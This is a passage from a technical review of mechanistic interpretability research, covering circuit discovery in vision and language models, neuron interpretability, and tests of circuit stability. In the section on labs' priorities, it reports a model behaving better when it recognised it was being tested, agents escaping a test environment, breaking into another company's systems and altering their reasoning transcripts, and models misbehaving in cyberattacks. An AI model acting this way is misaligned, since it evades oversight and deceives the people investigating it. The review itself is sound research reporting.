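where $u'$ is the feature's median activation across the dataset and $m$ is the target class's logit minus the average logit of all classes. The score is an attribution patching estimate for a single route. Suppose $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises $m$ by 2. The score is then $2 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 3$.

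The search works backwards from the output:

1. Pick the $k$ features in the last layer that contribute most to the target class.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edge scores to the features already picked, and keep the top $k$.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Averaging over tokens means the method doesn't have to calculate every effect of one token on another. This makes the search about 200 times faster, so it takes a few seconds per image. The disadvantage is that the graph doesn't show where information moves within the image.

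Gradients in vision transformers are often noisy because of the attention and normalisation layers. Kim and colleagues therefore adapted a method called LibraGrad, which removes or rescales some of the paths that gradients take backwards through the model. After this correction, the contributions of the features $a$ and the bias terms $b$ add up to the output:

$$m(a;b) = \nabla_a m^{\top} a + \nabla_b m^{\top} b .$$

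The circuits use only the feature contributions and leave out the bias part, which reflects interactions between features. The scores therefore still simplify what the model does.

They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. The table shows the circuits' faithfulness on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0% and the full graph scores 100%.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
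| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features chosen by total importance, ordinary gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features chosen by edges, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features chosen by edges, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons chosen by edges, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The gradient correction helped most in CLIP. The percentages are areas under a curve that runs from circuits with no features to circuits with all of them, so 94.1% is not the faithfulness of any particular circuit. The circuit in a diagram with three features per layer could score much lower. The method is applied to the residual stream, so the neurons in the last row seem to be single coordinates of that stream, and the comparison may not apply to neurons inside the MLPs.

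Kim and colleagues tested the edges separately, because a circuit can score well on the output even if its edges are wrong. They ablated a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activations of its later features fell. The average fall was 54 to 55% in all three models, compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. Rajaram and colleagues' method did as well or slightly better (55 to 57%), but its circuits were much less faithful. The edges therefore reflect real effects, although the advantage over random circuits is smaller than it was for faithfulness.

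### From green to Granny Smith

With three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple contains mostly features for the colour green in layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smith apples combines the colour and shape, and it continues to the end of the model.

Many of the edges connect near-copies of the same feature. For every pair of neighbouring layers, the feature most similar in direction to one in the circuit was also in the circuit. In all but three pairs of layers, the strongest edges joined such similar features. This should happen in a residual stream when nothing overwrites the information. The few steps where features combine into something new are more interesting. For instance, two features in layer 3 contribute about equally to one in layer 4 that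 closely resembles neither. The error node also seems to matter between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9, just before the apple feature appears, so the labelled features don't fully explain that step.

The same search can start from any feature instead of a class. For a layer 3 detector of upper-half curves, the search found colour-contrast features in layer 0, a line detector in layer 1 and a simpler curve detector in layer 2. The sequence resembles the curve circuits that Olah and colleagues described in InceptionV1. Another circuit builds a feature for the left side of an object partly from position detectors. Narrow position detectors in layer 0 feed a broader one in layer 1.

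One experiment tested whether a circuit can identify a misleading cue. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and in one of these images the "freight car" feature received input from features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Kim and colleagues found similar cues for seven classes, using a single image for each, and ablated one feature per class. They measured how well the model's scores separated images that contained only the cue from images of the real object, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ablations raised this measure from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 achieved by a method that uses all the training images, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. These results are better evidence of the features' roles than the labels alone.

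These circuits have readable parts, but they don't show which heads or MLPs turn green and round features into an apple feature. Vision models also lack the ready-made tasks used in GPT-2 research. Kim and colleagues point out that averaging over a class can blur different ways of recognising its members. They found that circuits for two images of the same class share more features in the later layers than in the early ones.

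*Inside the Visual Mind* (2026) tries to make feature labelling less subjective. Its toolbox, ViSAE, uses 64,000 test images and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts to name autoencoder features, then traces circuits between the concepts. Editing these concepts raised the lowest group accuracy on the Waterbirds dataset by 48.2%, which was 23.8% better than existing methods. The size of the gain suggests that the edited concepts affect the model's predictions, but the experiment doesn't test the circuit edges between them.

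### Are neurons readable after all?

All of this work assumes that neurons are too tangled to use directly. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this assumption was largely a mistake. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped write *Zoom In*, which made the problem famous.

Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, which researchers took as a sign of superposition. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car there.

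Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one concept comes to respond to related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately, and that another 7% have two related functions. These preliminary figures depend on the minimum activation counted and on how broadly one defines a function.

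Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many MLP blocks for each token. They report three main findings:

- Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others.
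- AI agents could write useful descriptions of neurons. A second model used them to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired after ablating the neuron.

The comparison with random text is an easy test, because a description such as "mentions of the *Titanic*" rules out most random passages. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated roles.

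Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" for both. A list of the texts that activate it would make it look less coherent than its output does.

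This finding is weaker than the claim "one neuron, one job" because it allows a neuron to do different jobs at different times. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts. In practical tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

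The number of neurons a circuit would need is a separate difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A circuit can therefore become larger and harder to follow even as the model needs a smaller share of its neurons.

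Another criticism is that a description that fits a neuron or learned feature on ordinary text may not predict what it does on an unusual input. This matters because one of the original aims of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour before it occurs, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

None of this new evidence comes from GPT-2 or a vision transformer. In GPT-2 small, individual neurons in MLP 10 were messy, but together they formed a clear "greater than" pattern, which gives some support to both sides. A direct test would be to build one circuit from MLP neurons and another from transcoder features for the same behaviour, then compare their sizes at equal faithfulness. Even if the neuron circuit were smaller, neurons would replace only the MLP features, and attention heads would still need to be explained.

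### Two laboratories change their priorities

Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks than two of the largest teams in the field. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models. Several co-authors, including Conmy and McDougall, had also worked on circuits in GPT-2 small.

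One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately a small number of features reconstructed an activation. It now thinks it learned little from these scores, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. Practical tests were more informative, but the results were often disappointing. For instance, the team had predicted that classifiers built from a few features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this prediction was mostly wrong.

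The team now prefers simple methods and tasks with measurable results. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model showed no misaligned behaviour because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a circuit to do this, and Nanda (2025) used the result in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that simple steering can work better than more complex techniques.

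Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and they don't claim that it is useless or should stop. One commenter on the announcement objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that choosing projects by their expected usefulness could steer researchers away from such discoveries.

The available methods were also poorly suited to the behaviours that matter most in current models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the DeepMind team's view that most techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Henry connects this with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had altered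 parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, and nobody reported examining the model's internal activations.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from mainly trying to understand models fully, by splitting them into interpretable components, to favouring research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, and partial answers are needed more urgently. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems. Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate internal activity into text.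 These tools already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

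## Whether circuits hold on other prompts, samples and measures

Researchers find a circuit through an experiment that uses a particular prompt wording, sample of prompts, and scoring method. If the circuit describes how the model performs a task, changing one of these choices should make little difference. Several studies have tested this, many of them in GPT-2 small, with mixed results.

### Repeating both names

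The name-completion circuit should find the name that occurs twice and steer the model away from it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests it on sentences where this procedure gives no answer. One version inserts "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, so that both names occur twice. The other also adds another sentence, so that Mary occurs three times. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the full model, but Nainani and colleagues also ran the circuit on its own. The table shows the average logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind.

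| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain, which counts as a failure of faithfulness.

This happens because of how the circuit was tested. To run the circuit alone, Nainani and colleagues replaced every path outside it with an average. The heads that detect repetition keep their input from the second "John" but lose their input from the second "Mary", because Mary wasn't repeated in the prompts used to find the circuit. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal that John is repeated but not that Mary is, and they steer the name movers to the right answer every time. The researchers call this "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally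 between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary".

The full model still prefers "Mary", partly because heads 7.3 and 7.9 favour the second "John" even when nothing is ablated. The logit difference also depends on the order of the names: when both are repeated, it is about 2.8 if Mary comes first in the opening clause and 1.2 if John does. Head 2.2, a previous-token head, responds more strongly to whichever name came first, which may explain part of this difference.

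Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, and no others with a large enough effect to include. But they had to add 10 edges from the second "Mary" to the original 110, and another 10 when there was a third. These larger circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, which leaves more than a fifth unexplained.

### Moving circuits between wordings

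Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this kind of test systematically. They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based search described earlier, to find a circuit for each of several wordings of a task, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then scored each circuit on the other wordings. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another wording if it scored lower than that wording's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

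In GPT-2 small, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions for all three pairs of wordings. Circuits for name completion transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs and in neither direction for the other. Across three models and four tasks, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

A one-way failure is hard to interpret because it also occurs when one search happens to find a better circuit than the other. This seems to have happened in GPT-2 small. The circuit found on sentences that mention the subject first had a faithfulness of 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52 on them. On four of the six other wordings, the subject-first circuit was more faithful than the circuit found on that wording.

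Rai and colleagues also ran a slower search on GPT-2 small that patches each edge directly. Comparing the two searches helps separate real differences from errors in the gradient estimates. In the next table, "letters" are prompts with labels such as "Person X" instead of names. Each cell gives the faithfulness of the borrowed circuit, then that of the wording's own circuit.

| Circuit found on | Tested on | EAP-IG | Direct patching |
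|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Letters | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.90 |
| Letters | Names | 0.60 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| Names | Both names repeated | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
| Both names repeated | Names | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

With direct patching, the circuit for ordinary sentences and the circuit for sentences that repeat both names are interchangeable, which fits the reuse of heads that Nainani and colleagues found. The gap between names and letters remains, so it probably reflects something in the model.

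A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms without this showing in its faithfulness score. When half the prompts were name completion and half were repeated sequences, EAP-IG returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on name completion, worse than having no circuit. About 71% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to only one of the two single-task circuits.

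Rai and colleagues propose scoring every edge on every prompt, clustering the prompts that have similar scores, and finding a separate circuit for each cluster. On a mixture of the two tasks in GPT-2 small, this produced seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The method was less successful within a single task. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the clusters largely separated the wordings, but only four pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different wordings. For the remaining pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The researchers also had to choose the number of clusters within a task, which they wouldn't know for a new behaviour.

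### Circuits for a single prompt

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They found this harder than finding a circuit for a whole task. With 1,000 edges, circuits found on single name-completion prompts recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on average, while the task circuit recovered about 65%. An edge can get a high score on one prompt by chance, and averaging over many prompts reduces such errors.

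Their solution is to run the search on the prompt and on nine paraphrases, test all ten circuits on the original prompt, and keep the best. For name completion, they used nine other prompts from the dataset instead of paraphrases. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on multiple-choice exam questions. The ordinary search needed about 52% of the edges to do as well.

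Keeping the best of ten circuits could mean choosing one that scored well by luck. For one name-completion prompt, Wu and Barez found 66 edges shared by the task circuit and every circuit from the prompt and its paraphrases. Each circuit had about 500 edges, so most of them still varied. A more practical check used 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed gender bias. Switching off gender-related features in the best-scoring circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst-scoring circuit. The score therefore gives some indication of which circuits are useful for changing the model.

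### Drawing a new sample

Even with the wording fixed, a search can return a different circuit when given different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the bootstrap. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats. They then ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits by Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure also used for the Vi-CD runs.

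For name completion in GPT-2 small, the average overlap under the bootstrap was 0.67, and the circuits disagreed with the model on 11% of prompts. The overlap was 0.88 with new datasets from the same generator and 0.89 with paraphrased prompts. It may be lower under the bootstrap because each sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, which gives the search less information. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum bootstrap overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and the name-completion circuits don't reach it.

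The circuits for subject-verb agreement had a perfect overlap of 1.00, but this may have a technical cause. The reported KL divergence between these circuits and the model was exactly zero, which is hard to reconcile with the circuits and the model disagreeing on 8% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to three sources:

- **The effects themselves vary.** They patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average.
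- **Gradient estimates add noise.** With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.
- **The final selection is all or nothing.** A small change in an edge's score can move it across the cut-off, so slightly different averages can give quite different circuits.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and just 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. The two most common edges, from MLP 10 to the logits and from MLP 9 to MLP 10, were ones Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. The circuits seem to share a small core of edges, while many others change with the settings.

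Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to reduce the noise by changing how the search scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change by the gradient averaged over $K$ steps. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k),$$

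where $a_k$ is the edge's signal and $g_k$ the gradient at step $k$. Suppose the signal rises by 3 while the gradient is 0, then by 1 while the gradient is 1. Only the second rise affects the output, so the true effect is 1. CEAP gives $0\times3+1\times1=1$, but EAP-IG gives $4\times0.5=2$.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. In GPT-2 small and three other models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were similarly faithful. Some of the instability therefore comes from the search and can be reduced.

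Circuits differed much more between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them.

One pair of prompts shows how the overlap is calculated. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 edges, and the one for "The teachers the parent" has 754. They share 164, so

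$$J = \frac{164}{712+754-164} = \frac{164}{1302} \approx 0.126 .$$

Two random sets of these sizes would share about 16 edges, for an overlap of about 0.01. The circuits are therefore far more similar than random sets would be, but when Wu and colleagues used the first circuit on the second prompt, it favoured the wrong form of the verb.

The two prompts also test different things, although both are classed as "subject-verb agreement". The corrupted version of the first prompt changes the subject at the start, so the circuit has to carry the subject's number across several words. The corrupted version of the second changes only the last noun. This difference may explain part of the gap between the circuits.

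### Changing the score

A circuit can pass or fail depending on how researchers measure it. The usual faithfulness score for a prompt is

$$F = \frac{C-M'}{M-M'} ,$$

where $C$ is the circuit's result, $M$ the full model's, and $M'$ the full model's on the corrupted prompt. Wu and Barez replace it with

$$F_{\text{new}} = 1-\min\left(\left|\frac{M-C}{M-M'}\right|,\,1\right),$$

which penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model. On one exam question, $M$ was −0.04, $M'$ was −0.16 and $C$ was 0.10. The usual score is about 2.2, which looks like more than full recovery. The new score is 0, because the circuit is further from the model than the corrupted prompt is. By the same reasoning, the ratio of 2.59 for the name-completion circuit is a complete failure.

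Both scores become unreliable when $M$ and $M'$ are nearly equal, because a tiny denominator magnifies any error. On one verb-agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that the usual score was about 0.27 away from its ideal value of 1 for a 31-edge circuit and about 80 away for a larger one. They conclude that such extreme values are usually caused by the division, not a bad circuit.

The result can therefore depend on how researchers average over prompts. Suppose the full model's response, $M-M'$, is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.8 and 0.5. The circuit's relative errors are 5% and 400%, which average to about 200%. If we add up the responses first, the totals are 4.1 and 4.3, and the error is 5%. Wu and colleagues prefer the second method because it gives less weight to prompts on which the model barely responds. But it also lets errors in opposite directions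 cancel out, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned about. Adding up the sizes of the errors and dividing by the model's total response would avoid both problems, and gives 15% here.

A circuit's score also depends on what researchers ablate, not just on which heads it includes. On sentences with both names repeated, the 26 name-completion heads score 1.29 if researchers cut the edges from the second "Mary" and 0.77 if they keep them.

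The replacement value can have a similar effect. Méloux and colleagues cite *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) among the evidence for this. In their own results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, year-comparison circuits found with EAP-IG disagreed with the model on 20% of prompts when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, and on 41% when they were averages taken separately at each position.

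### Noisy searches or several mechanisms

Circuits may be unstable because the search is noisy and picks different unimportant edges each time. Or the model may have several overlapping mechanisms, and the search finds a different one depending on the prompts. Méloux and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the second explanation but don't prove it. Wu and colleagues argue that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist, because people can express the task in countless ways.

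For GPT-2 small, noise probably explains much of the variation between samples of the same wording. A better scoring rule can reduce this variation, and some one-way transfer failures disappear with direct patching. Noise is a poor explanation for the differences between some wordings, because random errors wouldn't sort the verb-agreement templates into two distinct groups, and the gap between names and letters remains when the search method changes. In a baseline from Rai and colleagues, circuits found on two halves of the same dataset had an overlap of 0.58, while the names and letters circuits in GPT-2 small had an overlap of only 0.30.

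However, a different mechanism can use the same components. Nainani and colleagues found that the model used the same heads with a few extra inputs. These inputs add edges, so the circuit looks partly different if only edges are compared. Comparing heads as well would show whether the model uses a new procedure or feeds new information into an old one.

An ablation experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Given two circuits, A and B, that both work on the same prompts, the experiment would remove three sets of edges from the full model, one set at a time: those found only in A, those found only in B, and both sets together. If the differences are noise, none of the removals should do much damage. If A and B contain alternative routes to the answer, as in the OR arrangement described earlier, only removing both sets should cause a large drop in performance. Removing the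 same number of randomly chosen edges with similar scores would show whether the drop is specific to those routes. In GPT-2 small, the experiment would also have to account for the backup name movers, which could hide the damage.

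## Models with known circuits, statistical tests and formal guarantees

Nobody knows the true circuit for any behaviour of GPT-2, so researchers can't check a search method's results against it. They have often used the hand-traced name-completion circuit as the reference instead, but that circuit is itself incomplete. If a search returns an edge that isn't in the reference, the search could be wrong or the reference could be missing that edge.

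### Programs compiled into transformers

One way around this is to build a model from a known circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) converts short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns operations that act on each position separately into MLPs, and operations that select positions and average their values into attention heads.

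One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP writes 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other token, so the input "xacx" gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these values up to each position, which gives 0.5 at the end. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds the MLP's values and one holds the fractions.

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and give every variable its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program also gave nearly perfect answers, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8). It had begun to store each token's target position as a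 single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position, so it no longer followed the program exactly. This change could not be detected from its answers alone. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, not a full validation.

### Trained models that follow a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Tracr programs supplied 85 of the circuits, and the other is a simplified version of the name-completion circuit in a model with six layers of four heads. The training works like this:

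1. Assign each variable in the program to a component of the network.
2. Run the network on one input, but give one assigned component its value from another input. Make the same swap in the program, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ.
3. Swap the values of components that have no assigned variable, and penalise any change in the output.

Gupta and colleagues added the third step because, without it, unassigned components took part in the computation. With the step added, swapping these components had little effect, but setting them to zero could still change the output. The circuit is therefore known only relative to the kind of swap used in training.

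In Gupta and colleagues' main comparison, which used 16 models, ACDC recovered the true edges best, and EAP-IG did about as well. Methods that learn a mask did significantly worse than ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that EAP did poorly because it relies on gradients, which became very small when the models were trained to perfect accuracy. The small gradients come from how these models were built, so EAP's poor result may not carry over to GPT-2. Each model also performs only one task, while a head in GPT-2 may serve many.

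### A benchmark on ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, score search methods on GPT-2 small and three larger language models. GPT-2 small takes part only in name completion, because it can't do the arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks. The benchmark measures a circuit's faithfulness $f$ by the logit difference, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model. A method must supply circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of edges kept. Two scores summarise the results:

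$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit can outperform the model by leaving out components such as the negative name movers. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any difference from the model's behaviour, so 0 is best.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries from three teams. One averaged the scores of four existing methods. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the prompts, and chose the rest by solving an optimisation problem. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores whole paths from the input to the logits instead of separate edges.

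The table gives results for name completion. The last column comes from a separate model with a known circuit and measures how well each method ranks true edges above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, GPT-2 small | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
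| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | – |
| Stable edges only | 0.02 | 1.89 | – |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | – |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all models and tasks. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner among the later entries, since the best method depended on the measure. The path method, for example, did well on GPT-2 small but had a CMD of 0.57 on Qwen2.5, not much better than random scores.

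CMD barely separates the methods on GPT-2 small. It also gives little weight to small circuits, because circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the range of $k$. A method whose circuits failed completely below 2% of the edges and were perfect above that would still score about 0.02. The CMD and CPR columns must come from different selections of edges, since a CPR of 2.30 would otherwise imply a CMD of at least 1.30.

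Patching each edge separately measures its effect exactly, but it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts, or that separate effects don't predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. ACDC's success on Gupta and colleagues' InterpBench models fits the second explanation, because ACDC tests each edge after making its earlier deletions. EAP did well on this known circuit but poorly on the InterpBench ones, so a method's rank depends on which purpose-built model researchers use.

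The benchmark also tests methods for finding where an activation encodes a single concept, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better at this than the activation's raw coordinates.

The paths that Brunello and colleagues found included 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-traced name-completion circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Their search may have missed real edges, or the hand-traced circuit may contain unnecessary ones.

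### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found evidence for unneeded edges. Their tests need no answer key, because they check properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often. With $\Delta$ for the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt, the test requires $|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12|<0.1$.
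- **Independence:** After the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the new edges. A real edge should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
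|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year comparison | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About half the edges of the year-comparison circuit and 20% of the name-completion circuit's could go without much loss of faithfulness.

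Both GPT-2 circuits did pass easier tests. They were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and removing them did more damage than removing the same number of edges from the rest of the model. But when removal meant substituting activations from corrupted prompts, removing either circuit did more damage than replacing everything in the model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

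The failures don't all count equally against the original studies. A circuit that scored 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because it would never outscore the model. Conmy and colleagues wrote the name-completion circuit as a graph with many edges that nobody had tested, which partly explains the minimality result. The minimality test also removes one edge at a time, so an edge with a working substitute looks unnecessary. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing other heads first.

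The independence result is harder to explain away. For name completion, it agrees with the earlier finding that the circuit is incomplete. For year comparison, Hanna and colleagues had shown that the components outside the circuit couldn't do the task, but those components' scores can still vary with the full model's. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss violations.

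### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every validation input. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, which assign logic gates such as AND and OR to its neurons.

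They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, even though the matching test intervenes on the neurons and doesn't just compare outputs.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. GPT-2 is far larger than these networks and performs far more tasks, so its size suggests more interpretations while its number of tasks suggests fewer. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones was larger than the logic-gate networks, and its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not apply to large language models, but argue that someone would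 have to show why it disappears.

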